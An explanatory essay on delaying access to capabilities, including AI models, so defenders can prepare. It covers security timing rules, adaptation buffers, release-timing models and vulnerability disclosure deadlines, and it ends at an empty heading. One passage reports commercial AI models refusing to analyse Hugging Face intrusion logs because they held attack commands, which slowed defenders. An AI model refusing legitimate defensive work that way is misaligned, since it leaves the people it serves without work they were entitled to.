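# Speed bumps as a policy tool: delaying access to a capability so that defenders have time to respond

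## What a speed bump is and what it needs in order to work

In technology policy, a speed bump is a deliberate, temporary delay before someone can obtain or use a capability, meant to give defenders time to prepare. The capability may be a working method of breaking into software, a laboratory technique, an irreversible bank transfer or an AI model. Defenders are the people who have to act during the delay to reduce harm, such as the programmer who maintains the software, a bank's fraud team, an inspector or a government. Computer security, finance and arms control have long used such delays. People are now debating their use in AI because some models find software flaws faster than people can repair them.

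A speed bump differs from a ban because it expires. It also differs from a licence, which depends on evidence rather than elapsed time and so may never be granted. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) recount that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, called in 2026 for AI oversight modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. A developer would have to prove a model safe before releasing it, and a model that failed would stay unreleased however long the developer waited. A permanent restriction divides people indefinitely into those who may have a capability and those who may not. In practice these categories blur, because a review period that the reviewer can extend at will is effectively a licence, and a pause renewed every six months is effectively a ban.

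Setting up a speed bump means accepting that the capability will eventually get out. Delaying harm has some value in itself, but most of the value has to come from what changes during the delay.

Speed bumps take three forms, which differ in what the defender gets. In a defender-first window, chosen defenders have the capability while the public does not. For example, in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model to a small group of organisations so that they could repair their own software. In a notification window, an authority learns of a planned step some time before anyone takes it, though it may never have access to the capability itself. A routine hold delays every transaction of a given type, whether or not it looks suspicious. A bank that holds each first payment to a new recipient for a day delays many honest customers to catch a few frauds.

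### Barriers, alarms and guards

People who protect vaults and nuclear sites have long thought about what a delay is for. Sandia National Laboratories' *Physical Protection 101* (2008), a training course on guarding biological laboratories, starts from the premise that no one can prevent every attack. Fences, walls and doors slow intruders down, but someone else has to stop them. The measure of a barrier is the time an intruder needs to defeat it.

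The security writer Winn Schwartau carried this reasoning over to computer networks; Schwartau (1998) set it out in *Time-based security explained*. The rule is one line:

P > D + R

P is protection time, which is how long the barrier holds. D is the time the defender needs to detect the attack, and R is the time the defender needs to react and halt it. The defender wins if P > D + R. Sandia's course gives nearly the same rule for buildings, but adds that only the delay after detection counts. This also follows from the formula, because subtracting D from both sides gives P − D > R. Each minute an intruder works unnoticed therefore leaves the defender one minute less to react.

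*UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), a set of US military design criteria, lists how long a thief takes at each stage of breaking into a protected room: 8 to 10 seconds to climb the fence, time to cross open ground at 10 feet a second, 1 to 2 minutes for the outer door, 2 to 4 minutes for a hardened inner door, and 3 minutes of work inside. The nominal total is 8 minutes 39 seconds, which fits the middle of each range plus a minute for crossing the ground. Suppose guards need 5 minutes to arrive after the first alarm, and each sensor trips the moment the thief starts on its barrier.

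| Where the first alarm sounds | Time the thief still needs | Guards arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Fence | 8 min 39 s | 3 min 39 s early |
| Outer door | 7 min 30 s | 2 min 30 s early |
| Hardened inner door | 6 min | 1 min early |
| Inside the room | 3 min | 2 min late |

The barriers are the same in every row. If the only sensor is a motion sensor in the room, the barriers still delay the thief by more than eight minutes, but only three of those minutes help the guards. The type of sensor also matters. A simple contact on the inner door trips only when the door opens. By then the thief has already spent three minutes on the door, so hardening it hasn't improved the guards' chances, and they are again two minutes late.

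Aragon (2013), in *Nuclear Security Physical Protection System Design*, defines the critical detection point as the last sensor that still leaves the guards enough time to respond. In the example it is the inner door, if its sensor trips at the first blow. Aragon also distinguishes three reasons the guards may arrive too late: the alarm comes late, the barriers after it are too weak, or the guards are slow. Each needs a different remedy, and a thicker fence in front of the first sensor remedies none of them. The US military handbook *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A* likewise counts delay from the first point of detection, and the National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025) still lists "delay after detection" first among its principles for barriers.

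A delay that defenders don't use still postpones the harm. A thief who spends an hour getting through an unwatched fence steals an hour later, but the hour doesn't help the guards. Similarly, if an AI company keeps a dangerous model to itself for six months, tells nobody and does no defensive work, it postpones the harm by six months, but the world is no better prepared on release day.

An alarm by itself is not enough either. "Detection without assessment is not detection," according to Sandia's course, because guards who get false alarms all night need someone to tell them which one is real. The course also covers who has the authority to start the response, on what criteria, and over which channel. These steps can take up most of the time between the attack and the repair. Schwartau gives the example of a computer network whose intrusion detector notices an attack in 10 seconds. Alerting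 the person on duty takes 2 minutes, that person needs 5 to reach a keyboard, and the repair takes 2 more, for a total of 9 minutes 10 seconds. These are optimistic assumptions, since some organisations took as long as 64 hours over the alert alone. Schwartau has also seen companies come to a near standstill during an attack because nobody had decided beforehand what to do.

The three forms of speed bump differ in when the defender receives an alarm. In a defender-first window or a notification window, the message to the defender serves as the alarm, so in principle the whole period is available for the response. A routine hold begins before anyone has raised an alarm, so the defender must both find the suspicious transaction and stop it before the hold ends. A bank that spots a fraud 20 hours into a 24-hour hold has 4 hours left to stop it.

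There is one respect in which policy is harder than vaults. Engineers can test a steel door with a torch and write down the result. Nobody can do that for a network, and Schwartau therefore sets P at zero and asks only how much damage an attacker could do in the time D + R. A policy delay falls somewhere in between. It has an official length, but it ends early if the capability turns up elsewhere, and the people who set the length rarely control that. (Formal models of release timing try to put numbers on the problem.)

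### Toner's adaptation buffer

The most developed case for delay as a policy for AI misuse comes from Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025), she argues against a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models out of malicious hands by tracking advanced chips, securing the models' trained parameters and building safeguards into the models. Toner accepts nearly all of their premises, including that AI may well make it much easier to hack a power grid or engineer a pathogen, that some people will try, and that a single success could be a catastrophe. But she thinks that trying to keep these models from malicious users indefinitely would both fail and endanger freedom.

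Her reason is that the cost of training the best model in the world keeps rising, while the cost of matching any given level of performance falls steeply once somebody has reached it. A policy aimed at the frontier can therefore concentrate on a few enormous computing clusters, while a policy aimed at a fixed capability has to cover an ever larger number of ever smaller machines. Misuse depends on a fixed capability, because the amount of help a novice needs to make smallpox does not grow as the frontier advances. Toner asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a handful of enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

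The evidence supports the premise about cost. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that, according to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). Running models has also become cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year over five years. Estimates of this rate vary with the test and the level of performance, and those cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year. Toner's point is about how many people can build a capability, and only training costs bear directly on that. Running costs affect how many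 can afford to use a capability that already exists, but both kinds of cost have fallen.

If restriction can only delay a capability's spread, it makes sense to use the delay to prepare. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, when society knows what attackers will soon be able to do. For cybersecurity, she suggests using it to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the newest models into defensive software, and plan for recovery from large attacks. For biology, her suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, disease surveillance, stockpiles of protective equipment, and vaccines that work against whole families of pathogens. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas as a sketch.

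Developers can lengthen the buffer in two ways. They can delay wide availability, for instance by keeping new models private while openly available equivalents lag behind, and Toner favours this much restriction. They can also anticipate the capability earlier, through forecasts and trials that measure how much a model helps novices with dangerous tasks. The second method is easy to undervalue. In the burglary analogy, it moves the alarm out towards the fence, which gives defenders more time without further delaying anyone's access.

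Toner wrote in 2025 that the buffer is often only a couple of years, measured from when a task needs a world-class computing cluster to when it runs on a gaming chip. That estimate already looks too long. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, includes one from August 2025 that models on consumer hardware match the frontier within a year or less. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and whose makers cannot recall them, trail the frontier by even less. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, put their lag in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. In October Epoch AI found a lag of 6 to 7 months. The tests differ, so the figures do not show whether the gap is still closing, but they do suggest that a defender whose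 preparations take two years should not count on a buffer that long.

Toner doubts the world would cope if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived together, alongside economic and geopolitical upheaval. Defenders might not respond in time even to a single threat. Someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave hardly any buffer, or infrastructure operators may prove very hard to reform. Her argument also excludes AI takeover. Societies have long experience of criminals using new tools and have usually coped by adapting, but they have no experience of machines more capable than themselves, and Toner is much less hopeful that adapting as they go would work there. A delay meant to keep AI systems under human control therefore needs a separate justification.

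Her argument is weakest on the response. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that defenders of software may have needed only a few weeks' lead on Mythos because they could patch their own code. Vaccines, stockpiles and resilient infrastructure take far longer, so much of the work against biological threats has to come before the model. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares a buffer without a plan to China's "zero Covid" years. Strict controls gave the country two years of near-normal life, but too few elderly people took the vaccine, and a wave of deaths followed when the controls ended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as uneven and largely untested.

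### Changing the capability or adapting to it

Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI as a chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, a first harm follows, and then wider damage follows. They use "capability-modifying interventions" for measures that act on the first two links, by changing what developers build or who can get it. "Adaptation" covers measures that take the capability and its spread as given and act on the later links. The distinction resembles the one in climate policy between cutting emissions and building sea walls.

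Adaptation can avoid attempts to cause harm, defend against them, or reduce the damage when they succeed. Suppose criminals use AI to write convincing fraudulent emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The company can avoid some of the attempts by making the staff's contact details harder to find. It can defend against the rest by training staff to recognise such emails and limiting how many employees can open sensitive files. It can also plant misleading documents on its servers, so that a successful theft does less damage.

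Under this scheme, a speed bump is a hybrid because it acts on the spread of a capability but helps mainly through adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step, because it gives society more time to adapt. They do not expect adaptation to happen on its own. Society has to identify the risk, choose a response, carry it out, measure whether it worked, and then repeat the process. With smoking, decades passed between a wide understanding of the danger and effective measures against it, which is longer than any plausible delay in AI.

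### Five questions for any speed bump

Five questions summarize the rule from physical security and the arguments about AI, and they apply equally to a one-day bank hold and a frontier model.

1. Is the right party delayed? The delay has to slow the people who would do harm, or the accident that would cause it, more than it slows the defenders. A hold on publishing a defect does little if criminals already exploit it, and it may keep users from protecting themselves.

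2. Does a warning reach someone able to act? Ee and Kraprayoon observe that the launch partners in Anthropic's early-access programme sit at the leading edge of the software industry, while hospitals, utilities and port authorities sit at the other edge, with old systems and few security staff. Sending such an organisation a warning, or even the model itself, is some way short of giving it the means to respond.

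3. Is the response shorter than the delay? Response time runs from the first warning until protection is in place, which for software means until users have installed the repair. Writing the repair is only part of it.

4. Can substitutes bypass the delay? A substitute is another route to the same capability: a rival's model, theft, or independent discovery. If one arrives in month two, a six-month delay was a two-month delay. An open-weight release is a particularly final substitute, since no later decision can withdraw the copies.

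5. What does waiting cost? Most people whom a speed bump holds up mean no harm. The knowledge of virology that might help a terrorist also helps students and doctors, and Bernardi and colleagues note that restrictions on AI tend to be blunt in just this way. Ee and Kraprayoon, who favour early access for defenders, count further costs: useful products reach the market later, outsiders cannot check what a developer says about a model they cannot use, and a line appears between organisations that have the best AI and those that do not. These costs fall due whether or not the defenders do anything with the time.

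## How to calculate whether a delay protects anyone

The rule for guarding a vault assumes that the strength of the barrier and the guards' response time are known. When the barrier is a company's decision to withhold an AI model, nobody knows either in advance. Defenders may need two months or two years, and an attacker may find another route to the same capability next week or never. Two papers model these times as random. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a race between defenders deploying protection and adversaries looking for a substitute for the withheld model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models each step both sides take to repair or exploit a software flaw, but assumes that no substitute ever turns up.

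### A race between protection and substitutes

In Commey's race, chosen defenders receive a new AI model at time zero and everyone else receives it τ years later. Adversaries get the capability at time τ, or sooner if they find a substitute. The defenders therefore have a real head start only if they finish deploying their fixes before adversaries get the capability.

Commey assumes that defenders finish at a constant rate of μ per year and that adversaries find a substitute at a constant rate of λ per year. A constant rate means that the chance of finishing next week is the same however long the work has already taken. Defenders then take 1/μ years on average, and the chance that they have not finished after t years is e^(−μt).

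The chance that defenders finish in a tiny interval dt around time t is μe^(−μt) dt. That success counts only if the adversaries have no substitute yet, which has probability e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole window gives the chance that protection comes first:

∫₀^τ μe^(−(μ+λ)t) dt = μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The fraction μ/(μ+λ) is the chance that defenders would win if the window stayed open forever. The bracketed term is the chance that at least one side has finished by time τ. Lengthening the window raises only the bracketed term, which cannot exceed 1.

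In one of Commey's examples, μ is 0.5 and λ is 4, so defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months. The fraction is 0.5/4.5, or 1/9. For a one-year window, the bracket is 0.989, so the chance is about 0.11. A longer window could not raise it above 1/9. In the paper's illustrative baseline, μ is 2.5 and λ is 0.95, so defenders need just under five months on average and adversaries a little over a year. The fraction is 0.725, the bracket for the same window is 0.968, and the chance is about 0.70.

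| Length of window | Slow defenders, fast adversaries (μ = 0.5, λ = 4) | Fast defenders, slow adversaries (μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 6 months | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 1 year | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| 2 years | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| Unlimited | 0.11 | 0.72 |

For the slow defenders, a second year of delay raises the chance by about a tenth of a percentage point. If they instead deploy twice as fast and the delay stays at one year, the chance rises from 11% to 20%. In such a case, money should go to engineers who install fixes.

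The rate λ is the sum of the rates for each separate route to a substitute. Suppose adversaries would wait a year on average for a rival's model (a rate of 1 per year) and two years for a successful theft (0.5 per year). Then λ is 1.5 per year, and the average wait is eight months. A developer that secures its own model perfectly therefore removes only part of λ.

The baseline λ of 0.95 may well be too low for hacking. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, has measured a lag of 4 to 7 months before open-weight models catch up. If adversaries had to wait only that long, λ would be between 1.7 and 3, and the chance in the baseline would fall from 0.70 to between 0.45 and 0.58. Commey warns against taking λ directly from such figures, because a lag between release dates is not the time a particular group needs to obtain a model and use it. AISI also cautions that its measured lag doesn't predict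 how soon open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

The constant rates make very short windows look better than they are. With the baseline figures, the formula gives a two-month window a 0.32 chance of success, because under constant rates some defenders finish in the first few weeks. In practice, defenders can't skip writing, testing and installing a fix. If those stages take at least three months, a two-month window protects no one before it closes. Commey acknowledges that tasks done in sequence generally break the constant-rate assumption, and also leaves out fixes that don't work and chosen defenders who leak the model. The formula also describes one representative deployment, so a 0.70 chance for the organisations inside an early-access programme does not apply to a hospital outside it.

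### Whom a restriction delays

Most defenders, including volunteer programmers, small hospitals and local governments, are outside such programmes. Like adversaries, they can get the capability early only through a substitute, and they are often worse at finding one. Small hospitals will mostly wait for the delay to end, whereas a state agency or a large criminal group can steal a model's parameters, train a copy on its outputs, or buy access through an intermediary.

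Commey compares the groups by how long each has the capability, discounting later years at a rate ρ. A group that finds substitutes at rate λ has on average λ/(ρ(λ+ρ)) discounted years of access. This rises with λ, so a restriction leaves sophisticated adversaries with more access than outside defenders exactly when they find substitutes faster. In the baseline, ρ is 0.35, the adversaries' rate is 0.95 and the outside defenders' rate is 0.70. Adversaries then get 2.09 discounted years of access and outside defenders get 1.90, compared with 2.86 for both groups under immediate release.

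After one year of restriction, an adversary has a 61% chance of having found a substitute and an outside defender has a 50% chance. Immediate release would have made both certain to have the capability, a gain of 39 percentage points for the adversary and 50 for the defender. If the capability is equally useful to both, release helps the defender more.

The developer may still have reason not to publish the model, because the comparison leaves out opportunists, who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but would never steal one or train their own. A restriction keeps the capability from nearly all of them, and release would give them nearly the full 100 points. The capability may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In another of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries as to defenders.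 Release then adds 0.68 units of useful capability for the adversaries and 0.61 for the defenders, so the adversaries gain more even though they find substitutes faster.

Even if a hostile state already has an equivalent model, so that the restriction has no effect on it, Commey's condition for preferring release is demanding. The yearly harm that defenders could prevent with the model, plus its other yearly benefits, minus the yearly harm from extra opportunistic misuse, must exceed ρ times the one-off loss from making the model impossible to recall. The result could favor either release or restriction, and it no longer depends on the hostile state's abilities.

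Controls on AI have slowed defenders down in at least one documented case. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and its staff wanted AI help in analysing more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Commey, commercial models refused to process the logs because they contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis by running GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. A safeguard on models already on sale caused the problem, not a delayed release, and nobody measured how much time the staff lost to the refusals.

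The claim that restriction favours adversaries also relies on an assumption that is often false. Commey assumes that each group finds its substitute independently, but an open-weight release reaches everyone on the same day. That would narrow the gap between the groups, although not everyone who can download a model can run it. The Chinese company Moonshot recommends a system with at least 64 accelerator chips for Kimi K3, the open-weight model it released in July 2026.

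### Four release policies under 2,048 sets of assumptions

Commey compares four policies by social welfare, calculated as a model's discounted benefits minus its discounted harm and any one-off loss from a release that can't be reversed. Under controlled access, the developer keeps the model on its own servers or otherwise restricts access indefinitely. A defender-first window gives defenders access before the model is released publicly. The other two policies publish the parameters immediately, either with safeguards that a skilled user can remove or with almost none.

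The baseline uses only one set of guessed inputs, so Commey also varied thirteen of the inputs together, testing 2,048 combinations spread evenly over a reference range and then over a wider one.

| Policy | Welfare in the baseline | Best policy, reference range | Best policy, wide range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 44% | 33% |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31% | 24% |
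| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18% | 32% |
| Open weights, minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 7% | 11% |

Each percentage is the share of combinations of assumptions in which a policy does best. The percentages are not probabilities, and they change with the range of assumptions chosen. Controlled access does best in about 8% of the combinations in a narrow range and 32% in the wide one.

Controlled access ranks first in 25% of cases when the speed at which adversaries catch up is in the slowest quarter of its range, but in only 13% when it is in the fastest quarter, as one would expect when the restriction no longer holds adversaries back. The amount of opportunistic misuse matters considerably more, with controlled access ranking first in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of misuse and 38% in the highest. The share of cases in which open weights with safeguards rank first rises from 27%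 to 60% as each additional defender contributes more protection. A debate about release that covers only how quickly China or a criminal group will catch up therefore leaves out inputs that matter at least as much.

The defender-first window wins 642 of the 2,048 combinations (31%), but 118 of those wins are close to ties, with margins below 0.01 units of welfare. The typical margin between the best policy and the runner-up is 0.23. In the baseline, the best window lasts 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed, so Commey advises against reading that length as a recommendation.

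The reference range is also fairly favorable to defenders. It assumes they deploy protection in three months to a year on average, which excludes the two-year deployment in the example where a window almost never works. All these inputs are assumptions. Commey lists six unmeasured quantities that a real decision would need, including how long sophisticated actors take to get an adequate substitute and how long it takes to go from receiving a model to having working protection.

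### From a flaw to a patch, and from a flaw to an exploit

Landolt and colleagues model in detail the work that Commey represents by a single rate. In their game, an AI developer first decides how long to withhold a new model from attackers. A defender and an attacker then compete over a few software flaws for 48 weekly rounds. The developer picks the delay that works best when both sides play as well as they can.

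The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then install it gradually, and all of them have it nine weeks after it ships. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then use the exploit every week, doing less damage as more users install the patch. Shipping the patch also helps the attacker, who can find the flaw faster by comparing the old software with the new and working backwards from what changed.

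Each side can attempt one action a week, and an attempt succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model in use. If the probability is κ, the average wait is 1/κ weeks. For Claude Opus 4.6, the Anthropic model that preceded Mythos Preview, the estimated weekly chance of finding a flaw is 0.22 and of writing an exploit 0.14. An attacker using it needs on average 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 = 11.7 weeks. The same sum for other models, with one flaw and no shortcut, gives these averages:

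| AI models in use | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on both sides | 39.3 weeks | 34.7 weeks |
| Opus 4.6 on both sides | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Mythos Preview on both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Mythos Preview for the defender, Opus 4.6 for the attacker | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When both sides switch from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the attacker saves 4.6 weeks and the defender saves 3.0. The attacker's average lead grows from about a week and a half to three weeks. If only the defender switches, the patch ships about a week and a half before the exploit is ready.

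The defender's longer list of steps, which Landolt and colleagues cite, is only part of the explanation for the attacker's advantage. If AI made every step on both sides twice as fast, both sides' total times would halve, and so would the attacker's lead in weeks. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) supports this with a separate model. When AI speeds up the arrival of flaws, the attacks and the defence all by a factor of four, the long-run number of open flaws doesn't change.

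The attacker leads in the game for two reasons. AI does nothing to speed up installation, which still takes nine weeks while the attacker's preparation time shrinks. Newer models have also improved most at writing exploits. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, the estimated weekly chance of writing an exploit rose more than sixfold, while the chances of writing and of testing a patch each roughly tripled. With GPT-4o on both sides, the defender would ship first on average. The attacker's lead therefore depends on how these particular models developed, and a model unusually good at testing patches could reverse it. In the game, the defender's speed at testing and writing patches affects both the success of attacks and the defender's losses more than any of the attacker's abilities do.

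### What a 24-week head start achieves in the game

The game measures welfare in units of damage. One unit is the harm from exploiting an unpatched flaw for a week. Each action the defender takes also slightly reduces the defender's welfare. Frequency is how often the attacker attacks when both sides play their best strategies.

| Release of Mythos Preview | Attack frequency | Defender welfare |
|---|---|---|
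| Public release to both sides | 0.34 | −13.22 |
| Defender only, for 24 weeks | 0.27 | −9.74 |
| Defender only, for all 48 weeks | 0.26 | −9.47 |

Giving the attacker and the defender equally better AI does little for the defender. When both move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and defender welfare improves only from −13.79 to −13.22. The better model speeds up both patches and exploits. Giving the defender a model one generation ahead of the attacker's improves defender welfare by up to 3.75 units. An embargo that withholds the model from both sides creates no gap between them, so it forgoes this gain.

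The recommended window for Mythos Preview is 24 rounds, or about 168 days. Landolt and colleagues give the developer a penalty of 0.05 units for every week it withholds the model from attackers. The first 24 weeks add 1.2 units of penalty and improve the defender's welfare by 3.48. Another 24 weeks would add the same penalty but improve welfare by at most 0.27. As in Commey's race, most of the benefit comes early, so there is little reason to extend the delay.

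The window's length depends heavily on choices that have little to do with Mythos. With one flaw in the game instead of two, the best window is 12 weeks. The game becomes too large to solve with more than three flaws, yet Mozilla alone fixed 271 Firefox flaws that it found with Mythos Preview. The weekly charge of 0.05 is also assumed, and a higher charge shortens the window. Landolt and colleagues say that the game identifies a strategy, not a precise duration. Their finding that some head start is better than none is more robust. They redrew the estimated abilities at random 150 times for each of four successive pairs of models, and a head start remained the best policy in 80 to 95% of the draws.

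### How far to trust the estimates

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 estimated the abilities by playing a panel of five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each simulated expert read published test results and estimated the chance that a given AI model would complete one step in a week. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had developed this method in *Scalable Delphi* and tested it by hiding an AI system's score on a hacking test, showing the panel the scores of other systems, and asking for the missing one. The estimates had correlations with the true scores of 0.91 to 0.98 for the two strongest models they used, and average errors of about 5 percentage points.

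However, the panels were much too confident. The true score fell within a panellist's plausible range in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the test. On the largest test, the biggest error came when the hidden system outperformed every system the panel had seen. Mythos Preview was in the same position when it appeared. The check also covered only test scores, while the game needs weekly chances of success in real work, which nobody has observed. The game's random draws used the spread of opinion among five characters played by one model, and the characters presumably share many of that model's errors. The figure of 80 to 95% therefore deserves less confidence than it seems to.

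The nine weeks for installation have a firmer source but are probably optimistic. They come from the security company Edgescan, which found that software companies took an average of 63 days to fix a flaw. According to Help Net Security's *Download* (2025), that was the fastest sector, and construction companies took 104 days. The average also understates the time to full coverage, since many organisations take longer and some never finish. CyberScoop reports a Verizon study of more than 13,000 organisations, which in 2025 had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on a US government list of those that attackers were known to exploit. If a quarter of organisations never install a patch, an exploit stays useful against them indefinitely, no matter when the patch shipped.

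The game also assumes that the set of flaws doesn't change. In practice AI keeps finding new ones, which wait in a queue until people deal with them. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models such queues and concludes that finding flaws faster isn't enough to protect an organisation whose repair capacity stays the same. For such an organisation, a head start could just produce a longer list of known, unrepaired flaws.

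The game's most serious omission is the possibility that attackers get access to the new model, or anything like it, before the developer allows it. *Who Pays?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, mentions reports of unauthorised use of Mythos despite the tight restrictions. Rivals also catch up. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest ever jumps in hacking ability from two models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so Anthropic never had sole control over when such abilities would spread.

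Commey's λ gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The chance that no substitute has arrived by week 24 is e^(−λ × 24/52), which is about 65% with the baseline λ of 0.95, so roughly one window in three would end early. If substitutes took 4 to 7 months on average, the chance of a window lasting all 24 weeks would be only 25 to 45%. A window that ends early may still help, because defenders keep whatever they have repaired by then. But the gains in the table above assume that the window lasts its full length, so they are better read as an upper limit when it may end early.

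Landolt and colleagues also assume that the developer has unusually good motives, because it counts all of the defender's losses as its own. A real company bears only part of those losses. It might release a model too early to win customers or, as Commey points out, restrict it for longer than is good for society because controlled access protects its subscription revenue.

Finally, both models assume that defenders work at full speed once they have access. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) lets a bank decide how hard to look for flaws in its own software. How much the bank does during the window depends on how much it must pay if an attack succeeds. Greater liability isn't always better in this model, because an attacker who expects the bank to make repairs will hurry, and the bank may then spend more on defence than it saves in harm. Longer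 windows justify the same or greater liability, since the bank can work while the attacker is still shut out. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a similar problem of motive for ordinary software flaws, where the length of the delay affects how quickly a vendor writes a patch.

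## Vulnerability disclosure: giving software makers time before a flaw is published

Researchers have delayed the publication of software flaws under written rules for more than two decades, so this case has better evidence than most. A researcher who finds a vulnerability (a security flaw) usually reports it privately to the vendor, the company or volunteer project that makes the software, and publishes the details only later. The delay gives the vendor time to write a patch, while attackers who haven't found the flaw themselves have to wait for the details.

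### From a private report to an installed patch

*How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026), by a member of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, describes what happens after a report arrives. The vendor first confirms the flaw, decides how urgent it is and assigns it to a programmer. The programmer writes a patch, colleagues review it, and testers check that it closes the flaw without breaking anything else. Some patches also need a partner's approval, as when a mobile network has to accept an update for phones. The vendor then delivers the patch and users install it, sometimes having to restart before it takes effect.

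Users stay exposed until the last of these steps. The patch also gives attackers a strong hint about the flaw, as in Landolt and colleagues' game. Some disclosure rules therefore contain two delays, one for the vendor to write the patch and another for users to install it before the researcher publishes the details.

### A deadline that also binds the vendor

A disclosure deadline slows attackers and, unlike a simple barrier, also pressures the vendor to fix the flaw, because the researcher will publish on the due date even if the vendor has done nothing.

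For over a decade, Google's researchers let vendors choose when a vulnerability would be published, according to Project Zero (2019). Many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team then set a deadline of 90 days. By July 2025, it had applied that deadline to 2,131 vulnerabilities. Vendors fixed 95.5% of them in time, counting extensions, and the team published the other 95 without a patch. Of the 1,927 reported since February 2015, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day extension. One vendor's responses became 40% faster over seven years, and another vendor doubled the frequency of its security updates.

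These figures have no control group. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over those without a deadline, so some of the gain may have come from leaving other flaws open for longer.

Project Zero argues that publishing a few unpatched flaws helps attackers very little, while the threat of publication speeds up thousands of other fixes. Most of its reports describe only one part of what a working attack requires, and building the rest takes skill and money. Attackers with enough of both could usually find another way in. This argument depends on exploits being expensive to build, which was a safer assumption in 2019 than it is now.

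### The deadlines now in force

CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, passes researchers' reports of software flaws to vendors. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish earlier if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, or later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard, and vendors can negotiate the timing. When CERT/CC introduced the rule, the security trainer Alan Paller objected in *Government Technology* that "the bad guys don't need 45 days".

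Project Zero has changed its disclosure rule several times. In a 2020 trial, it published on day 90 regardless of when the patch came out. Willis (2021) replaced this with the "90+30" rule, which gave users 30 days to install any patch that arrived before the deadline. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, abolished those 30 days on 13 November 2026 and set out a schedule of shorter deadlines. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed three days later and covers the flaws Anthropic finds in other people's software.

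| Rule | Time for the vendor | Time for users after a patch |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, negotiable | No fixed period |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | 30 days |
| Project Zero, from 13 November 2026 | 90 days | Whatever is left of the 90 |
| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | 60 days | Whatever is left of the 60 |
| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | 30 days | Whatever is left of the 30 |
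| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | 90 days | 45 days |
| Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | 30 days |

Both Google and Anthropic allow only seven days when attackers are already using the flaw.

Abolishing the 30 days between patch and publication would give vendors more reason to patch early. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the examples of a flaw patched on day 47 and published on day 77, and one patched on day 83 and published on day 113. Users have 30 days to install the patch in both cases. If both flaws were instead published on day 90, the faster vendor's users would have 43 days and the slower vendor's users would have 7.

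In July 2025 Project Zero also began giving early notice. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the vendor's name, the product, the report date and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025) explains that many flaws lie in components such as chip drivers. The chip maker may have a fix ready long before phone makers include it in their updates, and until they do, phone owners don't get it. Early notice tells phone makers that a fix is coming. Project Zero's website still had a page for these notices in November 2026.

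### Why the best deadline is neither zero nor unlimited

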